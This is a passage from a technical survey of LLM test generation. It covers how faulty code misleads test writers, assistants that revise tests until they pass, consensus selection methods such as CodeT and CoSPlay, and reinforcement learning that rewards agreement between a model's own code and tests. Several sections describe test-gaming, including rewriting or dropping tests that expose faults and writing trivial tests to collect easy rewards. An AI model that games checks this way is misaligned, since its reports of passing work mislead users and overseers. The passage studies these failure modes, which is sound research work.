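Here |T| is the number of tokens in the test, and P is the probability the scoring model assigns to each token given the code and the earlier part of the test. The score is the average logarithm of these probabilities. It is negative, and a score closer to zero means the model assigns the test's tokens higher probabilities on average. Averaging over tokens prevents long tests from scoring worse just because they are long.

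Three openly available models scored tests written by other companies' models. This arrangement prevented a model from favouring its own style.

| Scoring model | Misguided tests, faulty code shown | Misguided tests, repaired code shown | Effective tests, faulty code shown | Effective tests, repaired code shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −1.21 | −1.31 | −1.30 | −1.23 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | −1.59 | −1.75 | −1.75 | −1.64 |
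| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.29 | −2.43 | −2.50 | −2.42 |

All three models assigned higher probability to misguided tests after seeing the faulty code, and to effective tests after seeing the repaired code. The differences look small because they are averages per token. Over a test of 50 tokens, a log-probability difference of 0.10 per token adds up to 5, which makes the whole test about 150 times as likely (e⁵ ≈ 148).

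This check keeps the test the same and changes only the code, so the difference must come from the code. It also shows that the effect does not depend on the test and the scoring model having the same developer. It does not establish that the model represents the faulty behaviour as correct, because a model could give a test a higher probability for fitting the code in front of it, without representing what the programmer intended.

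### Stronger models and a model's own code

Zhao and colleagues found that configurations that were better at writing tests from repaired code also tended to be misled more by faulty code. The number of effective tests a configuration wrote from repaired code had a correlation of 0.90 with the number of misguided tests it wrote from faulty code, but a model that writes more tests will usually have more of both kinds. The correlation between the percentages, which allows for this, was 0.72.

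Reasoning models followed the same pattern. With faulty code, 4.6% of their tests were misguided, compared with 2.9% for models without extended reasoning. Turning on reasoning raised the share from 3.2% to 3.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 3.6% to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. This may be because a model has to understand what the code does before it can copy the code's behaviour accurately. A weaker model might write an expected output that matches neither the faulty code nor the correct code.

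Huang and colleagues found no strong link between how well a model wrote MBPP programs and how easily faulty code misled it. This result is not directly comparable with that of Zhao and colleagues, who measured ability by the tests that a model wrote from repaired code. The models in the later study were also much stronger. That study covered only 13 configurations, some of them versions of the same model, so its result is best taken as a warning that better models will not necessarily solve the problem, and it is weak evidence about models released since.

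Huang and colleagues also found that faulty code in the prompt reduced test correctness less, on average, when the model writing the tests had also written the code. Replacing a correct program with a faulty one lowered the share of correct tests by 8.5 percentage points when the code was the model's own, compared with 17.1 points when it came from elsewhere.

The average hides large differences between models and benchmarks. When the code was faulty rather than correct, StarCoder lost 18 points on HumanEval with others' code and 41 with its own. GPT-4 did slightly better on the same tasks when others' code was faulty, but lost 16 points when its own was. On MBPP, GPT-4 lost about 13 points in both cases. These results make it hard to conclude that language models in general resist their own mistakes.

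Even if the average holds, it does not show that a model's own tests are more independent of its programs. A model that has misread a task may write the wrong expected output whether or not it sees its program, and then seeing the program would do little further harm. The study did not test this explanation. It does show that a test writer can be misled by code it did not write, so giving the program to a different model for testing does not by itself remove that risk.

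### Replacing the code with a description

Hiding the code is easy when the test writer has a good request to work from. For existing software there may be no request, so the code is the main record of what the program should do. Zhao and colleagues propose first asking a model to describe what a method is meant to do, while warning it that the code may contain a fault. A model then writes tests from this description and the surrounding class, without seeing the method's body.

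In a more demanding version, the model first looks for logical mistakes and missing safeguards, such as not handling empty input. It then describes how the method should behave once these are corrected. The table compares both versions with several alternatives, averaged over the 13 configurations. The last two columns give the number of methods, out of 318, with at least one misguided test and with at least one effective test.

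| What the test writer received | Misguided tests | Effective tests | Methods with a misguided test | Methods with an effective test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% | 62 | 45 |
| Faulty code and the basic description | 3.80% | 3.17% | 61 | 52 |
| Faulty code, with instructions to look for faults first | 3.85% | 3.06% | 66 | 54 |
| Neither code nor description | 1.62% | 2.52% | 29 | 55 |
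| Basic description only | 2.69% | 4.50% | 48 | 73 |
| Description written after looking for faults | 1.91% | 4.98% | 42 | 87 |

The description helped much more when it replaced the code than when it accompanied it. Looking for faults also helped little while the code was visible, but it made the description considerably better. The summaries in *On the risk of coding before testing* may have failed because they did not replace the code. That paper also compared the summary with the original task description, whereas here the description was compared with the faulty code, and no original request was available.

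When the code was removed and nothing replaced it, the tests found faults in 55 methods, compared with 45 when the code was shown. But many of these tests were guesses, and only 57% passed on either the faulty or the repaired version, compared with 81% of the tests written from the basic description.

In the Commons Lang example, the description said that the method should compare contents, and the resulting test correctly expected "true" for the String and the StringBuilder. A second example shows why looking for faults can matter. A method for building part of a web page inserted text without converting characters with a special meaning in HTML. The basic description repeated this omission and led to three misguided tests and no effective ones. The more demanding version added the missing conversion, and the model wrote five effective tests and no misguided ones.

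### How good the descriptions have to be

To find out where the method fails, one of the researchers and an outside annotator read 636 descriptions of the more demanding kind, half from Gemini 2.5 Pro and half from Qwen3-Coder-Plus. They recorded whether each repeated the fault, described the corrected behaviour or did neither.

| What the description contained | Gemini: methods | Gemini: faults detected | Qwen: methods | Qwen: faults detected |
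|---|---|---|---|---|
| The corrected behaviour | 198 | 80 | 151 | 55 |
| Neither the fault nor the correction | 72 | 14 | 101 | 17 |
| The fault | 48 | 6 | 66 | 14 |

Gemini's descriptions repeated the fault for 15% of the methods and Qwen's for 21%. Many of the remaining misguided tests came from these faulty descriptions. Half of the 48 faulty Gemini descriptions led to at least one misguided test, compared with 13 of the 198 that described the corrected behaviour. An intermediate description can therefore pass on a fault, though less often than the code itself does.

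A correct description was not enough to find the fault either. When Gemini's description included the corrected behaviour, its tests detected the fault in only 40% of cases, and for Qwen the figure was 36%. The test writer had the information it needed in these cases and did not see the faulty code, so the misses came from the tests themselves. Some tests, for instance, did not try an input that would reveal the fault, or did not run. Many of the misses that seem to come from seeing the fault would therefore remain even if the test writer never saw it.

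The advantage of a description persisted when models revised their tests. Over three rounds, the researchers returned the error message from any test that did not run and asked the model to correct its suite. The table shows the average increase from the first attempt.

| What the test writer received | Additional effective tests | Additional misguided tests |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 17.6 | 31.8 |
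| Description | 35.7 | 18.1 |

Revision produced more misguided tests than effective ones when the prompt contained the faulty code, and the reverse when it contained a description. So revision can make a test suite larger and easier to run while adding more tests that protect a fault than expose it.

Descriptions made the tests only slightly worse for correct methods, so in that respect they are also safe to use when nobody knows whether the code is faulty. But the tests for correct methods were already unreliable. On average, 37% failed on correct code when the model had seen that code, and 39% when it had seen a description. Searching for faults can also lead the model to invent requirements. For faulty methods, the search raised the share of tests that failed on both versions from about 16% to 18%.

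The technique depends on the model inferring what the programmer intended from a name, some surrounding code and general knowledge. That is easier for a well-known text-comparison method than for a rule specific to one company. Zhao and colleagues warn that models may lack the necessary knowledge for private or specialised software, and that a description of a single method may omit how it depends on the rest of the program. The models may also have seen Defects4J's tests in training, although the researchers argue that the consistent gains from descriptions suggest the models aren't relying on memory alone. The original request, if available, has an advantage over any description reconstructed from the code because it records what somebody wanted before the fault existed.

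## What is lost when code and tests are revised until they agree

A coding assistant that has written a program and its tests usually runs the tests. If one fails, the assistant changes the program or the test and tries again until everything passes. Each change assumes that the part being changed was wrong.

Take the leap-year function that ignores centuries and a correct test that expects "false" for 1900. The test fails, and the assistant has three choices:

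- change the code by adding the rule about centuries, which makes the function correct;
- change the test to expect "true", which turns an effective test into a misguided one;
- drop the test, which leaves century years unchecked.

All three end with a passing suite, so someone who sees only the final result can't tell which one happened. If the function had been correct and the test wrong, changing the code would have been the mistake instead.

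### Which side is wrong?

Suppose that, for a given input, programs give the wrong output 30% of the time and tests expect the wrong output 20% of the time, independently of each other.

| | Test right | Test wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program right | 56% | 14% |
| Program wrong | 24% | 6% |

Only the code is wrong in 24% of cases, and only the test is wrong in another 14%. In this combined 38% of cases, a tool that always drops the failing test therefore discards a correct test 63% of the time, while a tool that always changes the code alters correct code the other 37% of the time.

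If the output can only be "true" or "false", two wrong answers always match. A tool that always changes the code ends up with programs that are wrong 20% of the time, because they now match the tests. A tool that always rewrites the test leaves the programs wrong 30% of the time and makes the tests wrong in the same cases. Either way, the code and tests agree completely, and both have the error rate of whichever side the tool left unchanged. Dropping failing tests raises the share of correct tests from 80% to 90% among those that remain, but it doesn't improve any program.

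When the code and the test share an error, the test passes, so the error never triggers a revision. If both are wrong together in 12% of cases instead of 6%, with the same overall error rates, the share of cases where only one is wrong falls from 38% to 26%. The revision loop then has fewer disagreements to resolve and finishes sooner, but twice as many errors go unnoticed.

The better policy depends on how reliably the model writes programs and tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, measured both for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. On MBPP, 66% of its programs were correct but only 36% of its tests. By the arithmetic above, when a program and a test disagree and only one is wrong, it would be the program just 22% of the time, so dropping the test would usually be right. After they trained the model, 70% of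 its programs and 79% of its tests were correct, and the 22% rose to 62%. Better tests can therefore reverse the choice, although both percentages are too high because a faulty program still gives the right output for many inputs.

*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) found that on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, detailed feedback led to worse repairs than a bare report that the program had failed when the model's own tests were wrong. A wrong expected output gives the model a specific wrong target, whereas a bare failure report leaves it freer to keep a correct program.

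### Test generators that discard failing tests

Some test generators treat every failing test as a mistake in the test, not the code. *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs* (Mathews and Nagappan, 2024) studies two such tools, CoverAgent and CoverUp, which both aim to run as many lines of the code as possible. CoverAgent discards any test that fails on the current code and asks the model to avoid writing similar ones. CoverUp shows the model the failure and asks for a repaired test. For comparison, the paper also covers GitHub Copilot, which at that time wrote tests without running them.

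Each tool wrote tests for 287 faulty programs by students on an introductory Python course. The researchers then ran each finished suite on the student's program and on a correct one.

| Tool | Suites produced | Expose the fault | Pass on both programs | Protect the fault | Fail on both programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 287 | 194 | 15 | 12 | 66 |
| CoverAgent | 287 | 0 | 116 | 171 | 0 |
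| CoverUp | 91 | 0 | 29 | 62 | 0 |

A suite protects a fault when it passes on the faulty program and fails on the correct one. CoverAgent and CoverUp exposed no faults because their design requires the suite to pass on the faulty program. The models did write tests that would have exposed faults, but CoverAgent rejected 470 of them and CoverUp rejected 400.

The filters also removed many bad tests. CoverAgent rejected another 1,296 tests that failed on the correct program as well as the faulty one, and 66 of Copilot's unfiltered suites had the same defect. Every program in the study was faulty, which is the worst case for a filter that treats the code as correct. If programs were wrong only 2% of the time and tests 20%, dropping the failing test would be right in 92% of disagreements in which only one of them was wrong. Dropping failing tests is reasonable for regression tests of established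 software, but a poor choice for a program that a model has just written.

Counting suites also makes misguided tests look more common than they are, because a suite is counted even if only one of its tests is misguided. Zhao and colleagues, who counted individual tests, found far lower rates.

Established software can also contain old faults. SymPy, an open-source mathematics library, had the wrong Morse code for the digit 1 for more than three years. When Mathews and Nagappan gave the faulty code to CoverAgent and CoverUp, both tools discarded the tests that encoded a 1, so the finished suites did not test the faulty entry.

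These results describe the tools of 2024, and it is unclear how many commercial test generators still work this way. The practice continues in research. In their regression-testing study, Charoosaei and colleagues (2026) revised tests until they passed on faulty code, and a method from May 2026 discards tests that none of its candidate programs pass.

### Letting many programs and tests judge each other

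That method is CoSPlay. Instead of always siding with the code or always with the test, it generates 16 programs and 16 tests and lets the majority decide. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoSPlay*, describe up to five rounds of four steps:

1. Replace programs that fail every test.
2. Rewrite the test that the fewest programs pass, as long as at least one does, because it may share a mistake with those programs.
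3. Find the test that the most programs pass, short of all of them, and use it to repair the programs that fail it.
4. Replace tests that every program passes or that none pass.

The method needs no trusted data and no training, but it relies on the majority being right. Suppose that in the "same characters" task, 14 programs count letters and 2 correctly compare sets. The 14 pass a test that wrongly expects "false" for "aab" and "abb", and the 2 pass a test that correctly expects "true" for a similar pair. If these are the only disputed tests, step 2 rewrites the correct test, and step 3 changes the two correct programs to pass the wrong one. Once all 16 programs pass the wrong test, step 4 removes it because it no longer distinguishes between them, which leaves no test of the disputed point.

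If all 16 programs had started with the misreading, none would have passed the correct test, and step 4 would have replaced it. Hu and colleagues keep tests that no program passes in step 1 because such a test may be valid and expose a fault the programs share. They replace them in step 4 because such tests are more often wrong.

CoSPlay finally selects the program that passes the most generated tests, and it breaks ties by comparing outputs on further inputs. In experiments on four sets of mostly contest problems, the majority was right often enough to help, as measured by trusted tests that CoSPlay never used.

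| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Without CoSPlay | With CoSPlay |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tests | 14.6% | 78.3% |
| Correct programs | 19.0% | 23.3% |
| Correct final choice | 22.1% | 33.2% |

The accuracy of the final choice rose by half, which is strong evidence that the loop does more than produce agreement. The tests also became better at selecting among programs from the original model, with the chosen program correct 31.9% of the time, up from 22.1%. But we would expect part of the jump in test accuracy just from discarding tests that programs fail. On problems from Codeforces, a contest website, the chosen program was correct only 17% of the time, although 85% of the final tests were correct.

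Stronger models gained less. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the share of correct choices rose from 65.7% to 68.2%. Hu and colleagues also warn that if a model is too weak for the problems, false agreement between its code and tests can dominate and prevent steady improvement.

### Agreement as a training reward

The same loop can occur during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic check gives each attempt a score, or reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the reward comes from the model's own tests, a faulty program that passes them makes the model more likely to write the same fault again.

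Three methods train either one model to write both code and tests or a separate model for each: CURE (Wang, Yang and colleagues), *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | A program earns reward for | A test earns reward for | Trusted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | passing trusted tests | passing all correct programs and failing wrong ones | tests for 4,500 problems |
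| ZeroCoder | belonging to the consensus set | passing a consensus program and catching faults planted in it | none, or ten solved problems |
| Code-A1 | passing generated tests | being valid and making programs fail | a correct program for every problem |

CURE does without reference solutions, but it does not let the model's tests decide whether the model's programs are correct. Trusted tests do that, and the programs they sort into correct and wrong then serve to grade the generated tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues derived the reward for tests from a condition for when generated tests can rank programs. As the number of tests grows, a correct program will almost surely pass more of them than a wrong one if

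μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b > 0

Here p is the probability that a generated test is correct, and a is the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test. Circularity affects b, the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test. The derivation assumes that tests are independent and that a correct program never passes a wrong test. The first term counts tests that favour the correct program, and the second counts those that favour the wrong one.

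After training with CURE's reward, a was 36.5% and b was 9.1%, so μ is positive as long as more than about one test in eight is correct. Even poor tests can therefore help if their mistakes rarely match the programs'. But a and b are averages over many tasks. On a task where most programs and tests share a misreading, b might be 80%, and more than 56% of the tests would have to be correct for μ to be positive, but few would be because of the shared misreading.

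A simpler reward, which required only that all correct programs pass a test, raised a to 42.2% and b to 14.7%, because it gives no credit for failing incorrect programs. With the full reward, CURE improved the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct by an average of 37.8 percentage points in test accuracy and 5.3 points in program accuracy.

Wang, Yang and colleagues then used a tester trained with CURE as the only source of reward for another model, which improved about as much as it did with trusted tests. This is encouraging, but the tester had already learned from trusted tests, so the experiment still depended on trusted data.

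### Removing the trusted data

ZeroCoder provides the most direct evidence of what happens without trusted data. For each problem, the model writes eight programs and eight tests, and a selection rule picks a consensus set based on which programs pass which tests. Fan and colleagues compared this method with training on more trusted data and with simply rewarding programs that passed the model's own tests. The table shows average scores on programming benchmarks, in per cent, with ranges covering four selection rules.

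| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.0 | 30.4 | 34.7 |
| Tests written before training | 17.1 | 29.6 | 31.1 |
| New tests at each step, test writing not trained | 16.6 | 30.3 | 32.9 |
| Agreement, with both skills trained | 18.8–20.2 | 33.5–34.6 | 35.1–39.8 |
| The same, with ten solved problems | 21.1 | 35.8 | 42.2 |
| Trusted solutions and tests throughout | 21.6 | 35.4 | 43.2 |

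Rewarding models for writing programs that passed tests from an untrained test writer made all three models worse, though one by only 0.1 points. Fan and colleagues suggest that as the programs changed, weak tests could no longer distinguish correct programs from plausible but faulty ones. Training both code writing and test writing produced a gain instead, without any trusted data, which is the best argument for these loops.

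The gain occurred even though agreement did not always track correctness during training. Fan and colleagues checked the selected programs against official tests as training went on. With fixed selection rules, the share of wrong programs in the consensus set fluctuated and sometimes rose. The tests became better at catching planted faults, but for the 7B model, three of the four rules, including the one that produced the best programs, reduced the share of correct tests on LiveCodeBench from 84% to between 68% and 75%.

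The ten solved problems provided some trusted rewards but mainly served to readjust the selection rule before each training step. With this adjustment, all three models came within about a point of their scores from training on trusted data throughout, or slightly exceeded them. The comparison is somewhat noisy, since the best fixed rule for the 7B model scored 39.8 without the ten problems and 37.1 when it received them only as extra rewards.

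Trusted examples are not enough if easy tests receive full reward, because a test that every program passes creates perfect agreement but gives the model nothing to learn from. When Fan and colleagues kept the ten problems but removed the reward for catching planted faults, the 7B model scored 35.3, barely above its starting score.

Code-A1 discourages easy tests by using separate models with opposing goals to write the code and the tests. Wang, Yan and colleagues argue that a single model that sees its own code can write trivial tests to get easy rewards for its programs. In Code-A1, the test writer gets a higher reward when programs fail. The system checks every test against a reference solution and corrects any wrong expected output, so the test writer isn't rewarded for wrongly failing correct programs.

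In the experiments of the previous section, models that saw faulty code wrote better test inputs but wrong expected outputs. With this arrangement, Code-A1 keeps the better inputs and corrects the expected outputs. When the researchers hid the code from the tester, the 1.5B programmer's average score fell from 57.0% to 55.0%.

Using separate models for code and tests contributed little. Code-A1 scored only 0.3 to 1.5 points higher than a single model that wrote both and could not see the code when writing tests. Code-A1's two models began as copies of the same model, so they presumably started with the same misconceptions. The reference solution prevented shared misreadings from being rewarded.

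These training experiments all used models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Some related methods use other trusted data. For example, BACE relies on the fixed examples in each problem statement, as Cai (2026) notes in *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*.

Rewarding agreement can also fail outside programming. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) rewarded a small network for matching the majority of its own answers, and training collapsed in some runs. Running the code offers some protection, because a program that crashes gets no reward, however many other programs resemble it.

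### False passes that repeat

When code and tests share a misreading, the resulting errors don't average out during training, because the same wrong program passes the same wrong test every time. The case for training on imperfect tests often rests on errors averaging out. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) supports this idea with experiments that randomly flipped test results during training, but its controlled experiments drew new errors each time the model encountered a problem.

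*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined repeated errors of this kind, using test suites that accept certain wrong programs and so consistently reward particular mistakes. It found that these suites had only a limited average effect on new problems. Models improved whether they trained with the weak tests or stronger ones, and the share of reward going to wrong programs did not grow.

Training on larger tasks gives a similar result. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 300 code changes that had passed the tests during training on SWE-Gym, a set of tasks from real projects. It judged 87 wrong and 97 correct, and could not determine whether the other 116 were correct. The agents trained on this cleaned set of tasks still gained 2.8 to 5.1 points, so frequent false passes don't necessarily stop a model from improving. In both studies, however, the model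 did not write the tests, so their gaps had no particular reason to match its misconceptions.

Generated tests can reduce false passes if they are checked against something trusted. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), fewer wrong programs passed on 120 of 257 problems when generated tests were added to the original ones. The new tests also rejected some programs that had counted as correct. The researchers could investigate such cases because they had solutions they had already verified, and in one case they found that the new tests were right.

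Trusted tests don't prevent every kind of drift. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) describes training in which one model plants faults in correct programs and then repairs them. When test results were the only reward, the planted faults became unrealistic, so the researchers added reference faults to keep the exercises close to real repair work.

An agent can also keep writing its own tests during training without being rewarded when they pass. In *CodeLift* (2026), running a test only triggers a save of the current code, and trusted tests then grade each saved version.

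## Choosing among programs by agreement with generated tests

Instead of repairing a faulty program, a model can write many programs for the same request and submit one of them. The programs differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random, so a model that usually fails a task may sometimes solve it. *CODET* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured this with Codex, a family of early OpenAI programming models. When one of these models, code-cushman-001, wrote a single program for each HumanEval task, it was correct for 33.5% of tasks. When the model wrote 100 programs per task, at least one was correct for 77.4% of tasks.

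The user needs only one program, and without a reference solution nobody knows which of the 100 to choose. A perfect selection rule would gain roughly the difference between the two percentages. Newer models still have such a gap. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, solved 82.5% of a set of LiveCodeBench problems with one program and 98.2% with the best of twenty.

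### Counting the tests each program passes

The simplest rule is to run every program on every generated test and pick the program that passes the most. A correct program can then fail a few wrong tests and still be picked, which would be impossible if programs had to pass the whole suite.

When the rule compares a correct program with a faulty one, tests that both pass or both fail don't affect the result. The rule selects the correct program if effective tests, which only the correct program passes, outnumber misguided tests, which only the faulty one passes.

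*ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write about 200 programs and 500 tests per task. Among tests that some programs passed and others failed, on tasks with both correct and faulty programs, 18.8% on HumanEval and 26.3% on MBPP were more likely to be passed by faulty programs than by correct ones. Picking the program that passed the most tests raised the share of correct answers from 68.4% to 80.5% on HumanEval, but only from 66.8% to 68.6% on MBPP.

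### How CodeT scores a group of programs

Counting passes ignores another clue, which is how many programs behave alike. CodeT, the method that Chen and colleagues introduced, combines the two:

1. The model writes many programs for the request, 100 per task on HumanEval.
2. The same model writes up to 500 tests from the request and the function's header, without seeing any of the programs.
3. CodeT runs every program on every test.
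4. It groups programs that pass exactly the same tests. A group and the tests it passes form a consensus set.
5. It multiplies the number of programs in each consensus set by the number of tests.
6. It returns any program from the set with the highest score.

In symbols, a consensus set S with programs Sₓ and tests S_y has the score

f(S) = |Sₓ| × |S_y|

CodeT's approach comes from RANSAC, a method for fitting a model to data that contains many bad points. RANSAC looks for the model that fits the most points, assuming that bad points rarely fit the same wrong model. CodeT likewise assumes that the language model samples programs and tests independently and that two faulty programs seldom agree by chance. The second assumption fails when several programs share a misreading of the problem, because they then tend to make the same errors.

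In their experiments, Chen and colleagues used the square root of the number of programs, because they considered passing more tests stronger evidence than having more programs that behave alike. If the score were simply the number of programs times the number of tests passed, one program that passes five tests would tie with five programs that pass one test. With the square root, the single program scores 5 and the group of five scores about 2.2.

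### Two cases with ten programs and eight tests

Suppose a model writes ten programs and eight tests for the "same characters" task. A correct program compares sets of letters, while a program based on the usual misreading counts the letters. The table shows two possible outcomes. In both, one program crashes on every test and scores zero.

| | Misreading in programs and tests | Misreading in programs only |
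|---|---|---|
| Programs that count letters (faulty) | 6 | 5 |
| Programs that compare sets (correct) | 3 | 4 |
| Tests that both groups pass | 3 | 3 |
| Misguided tests | 3 | 0 |
| Effective tests | 2 | 5 |
| Score of the faulty group | 6 × 6 = 36 | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| Score of the correct group | 3 × 5 = 15 | 4 × 8 = 32 |

When only the programs contain the misreading, CodeT picks a correct one, while a random pick would be right 40% of the time. When the tests contain the misreading too, CodeT always returns a faulty program, while a random pick would be right 30% of the time. Selection by agreement therefore corrects errors found only in the programs or only in the tests, but amplifies errors found in both.

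Drawing more samples doesn't help in the second situation. With 100 programs and 80 tests in the same proportions, the faulty group wins 3,600 to 1,500. The larger sample only makes a correct choice by luck less likely.

Very few incorrect tests can be enough to change the result. The next table has the same six faulty programs, three correct programs and three tests that both groups pass, but varies the other five tests.

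| Effective tests | Misguided tests | Most tests passed | Programs × tests | √programs × tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | correct | correct | correct |
| 4 | 1 | correct | faulty | correct |
| 3 | 2 | correct | faulty | faulty |
| 2 | 3 | faulty | faulty | faulty |

Counting tests continues to pick a correct program the longest here because it ignores the number of programs that agree, and the misreading is more common among the programs than among the tests. It does worse when the tests are less reliable than the programs. With six correct programs, three faulty ones, two effective tests, three misguided tests and three tests that every program passes, each correct program passes five tests and each faulty one passes six. Counting tests therefore picks a faulty program, while multiplying the number of tests passed by the number of programs that pass them picks a correct one, by 30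 to 18.

The best rule therefore depends on whether the model makes the mistake more often in its programs or in its tests. We can't tell which from the passes and failures alone, because if we swapped the labels "correct" and "faulty" in any of these examples, every program would still pass the same tests and every score would stay the same.

### What CodeT gained, and where it failed

CodeT's gains were large for their time. The results below are the percentages of tasks solved with code-davinci-002, the strongest Codex model in the study.

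| Task set | One program | CodeT's choice |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 47.0 | 65.8 |
| MBPP | 58.1 | 67.7 |
| APPS, introductory | 27.2 | 34.6 |
| APPS, interview | 5.1 | 8.1 |
| APPS, competition | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| CodeContests | 0.7 | 2.1 |

These models are out of date, and today's models solve most HumanEval tasks on the first attempt, but the pattern in the results is still informative. CodeT added the most points where the model was already right about half the time. It added very few on contest problems, where correct programs were rare and the generated tests were poor.

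Both parts of CodeT's score contributed. With code-davinci-002 on HumanEval, choosing by the number of tests alone gave 58.4%, and choosing by the number of programs alone gave 55.9%. For the two weaker Codex models, counting only tests did worse than taking a single program. With GPT-3.5-Turbo's programs and tests, however, Sun and colleagues found that counting only tests did better than CodeT on HumanEval (80.5% to 78.0%) but worse on MBPP (68.6% to 71.9%). Counting programs seems to add most when the tests are unreliable.

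Chen and colleagues also measured harmful tests, calling a test "toxic" if the reference solution failed it but at least one generated program passed. Toxic tests are similar to misguided tests, but a single odd program among 100 is enough to make a test toxic, and one program rarely changes the result. They plotted the toxicity rate for each problem instead of giving an average. The Codex models wrote fewer toxic tests than CodeGen and InCoder, two weaker models, and gained more from CodeT on HumanEval.

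Five tasks that the paper describes in detail show how close the choice between two competing consensus sets can be. The table gives the number of programs and tests in each set.

| Task | What the faulty programs did | Faulty set | Correct set | CodeT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove vowels from a text | left capital vowels in place | 41 programs, 147 tests | 31 programs, 170 tests | correct |
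| Report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero | reported any withdrawal | 6 programs, 255 tests | 79 programs, 248 tests | correct |
| Sort a list in an order that depends on its first and last values | added up every value in the list | 4 programs, 138 tests | 3 programs, 158 tests | faulty |
| Report whether a text's length is a prime number | treated 1 as prime | 20 programs, 205 tests | 9 programs, 222 tests | faulty |
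| Find the smallest sum of consecutive numbers in a list | restarted the sum at the wrong moment | 16 programs, 102 tests | 7 programs, 96 tests | faulty |

In the vowel task, the correct set won by 947 to 941 only because of the square root. Without it, the faulty set would have won by 6,027 to 5,270. In the sorting and prime-length tasks, the correct programs passed more tests but lost because the faulty programs outnumbered them.

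The consecutive-sum task is the only one in which the programs and the tests share a misreading. The faulty set had more programs and passed more tests, so all three rules would have selected it. The program that Chen and colleagues print starts a new sum whenever the running total becomes negative, which is the right method for finding the largest sum. They attribute the failure to a misunderstanding that shaped both the programs and the tests, and call this the most common kind of failure.

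The CodeT paper reports that for 53 of the 164 HumanEval tasks, code-cushman-001 had written a correct program but CodeT ranked a different set of programs first. It attributes about a fifth of these failures to ambiguous requests, untested corner cases, missing import statements and similar problems, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the request. This assessment came from reading the cases, and it doesn't show how many of the tests contained the same misunderstanding as the programs. A failure of understanding may also just mean that the task was too hard for a 2022 model.

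When code-davinci-002 wrote the tests for the other models' programs, CodeT's success rate on HumanEval rose from 36.7% to 47.7% for CodeGen and from 44.5% to 47.1% for code-cushman-001. Because code-davinci-002 was both a different model from the program writers and a more capable one, the experiment can't separate the effect of independence from the effect of skill.

### What a few known answers add

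A reference point, such as a worked example in the request, can distinguish correct groups from faulty ones. Chen and colleagues first removed the examples from the HumanEval requests so that the model couldn't copy them into its tests. They then repeated the experiment with the examples left in.

| Model | One program, no examples | One program, with examples | CodeT, no examples | CodeT, with examples |
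|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-cushman-001 | 33.5% | 31.7% | 44.5% | 58.6% |
| code-davinci-001 | 39.0% | 34.8% | 50.2% | 60.4% |
| code-davinci-002 | 47.0% | 47.6% | 65.8% | 74.8% |

The examples made little or no difference to the results for a single program but raised CodeT's results by 9 to 14 points. This is probably because the model copied some of the examples into its tests, which gave CodeT a few tests that were certain to be right.

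On the harder task sets, the researchers added one example to each request and also tried discarding every program that failed that example. The table gives the percentage of tasks that code-davinci-002 solved.

| Task set | One program | Discard programs that fail the example | CodeT | Discard, then CodeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, introductory | 29.3 | 43.6 | 47.3 | 49.6 |
| APPS, interview | 6.4 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 16.1 |
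| APPS, competition | 2.5 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| CodeContests | 1.0 | 9.9 | 3.2 | 9.6 |

On CodeContests, one example known to be correct improved the result three times as much as all the generated tests together. Adding CodeT after the filter slightly lowered the result, which Chen and colleagues attributed to poor tests. Generated tests helped more on easier problems, where the model was better at working out expected outputs.

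### Grouping programs without generated tests

A selection rule can avoid the problem of wrong expected outputs by using only test inputs. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, ran its candidates on generated inputs, grouped the programs that gave identical outputs and ranked the groups by size.

This removes misguided tests, but it also removes the effective ones. In both cases in the first table, the largest group is faulty, by 6 to 3 and by 5 to 4, so grouping by outputs fails even where CodeT succeeds. When Chen and colleagues reproduced the method with code-davinci-002, it solved 55.1% of HumanEval, compared with 65.8% for CodeT. One cause was trivial programs that return nothing, or zero, for every input. These programs agree with one another and can form a large group, but generated tests would reject them.

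Symbolic equivalence partitioning, the method of Cho and colleagues, also does without generated inputs. It first discards programs that fail the examples in the request. It then compares the remaining programs by symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and records the conditions under which a program follows each path. A solver uses these conditions to search for an input on which two programs differ. Two programs go into the same group unless the solver finds such an input within a time limit. The method returns a program from the largest group.

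In one LiveCodeBench problem, all ten programs passed the examples. The solver then found that for the list 0, 0, −1, one program returned 1 and another returned 0. Further comparisons split the programs into four groups, and all seven programs in the largest group were correct.

Cho and colleagues tested seven open models on 164 tasks from HumanEval+ and 438 from LiveCodeBench, with ten programs per task. The table shows results averaged over the models.

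| Selection rule | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One program at random | 75.4% | 56.5% |
| Symbolic partitioning without the examples | 78.1% | 60.7% |
| CodeT | 79.3% | 61.1% |
| Symbolic partitioning with the examples | 82.6% | 64.7% |
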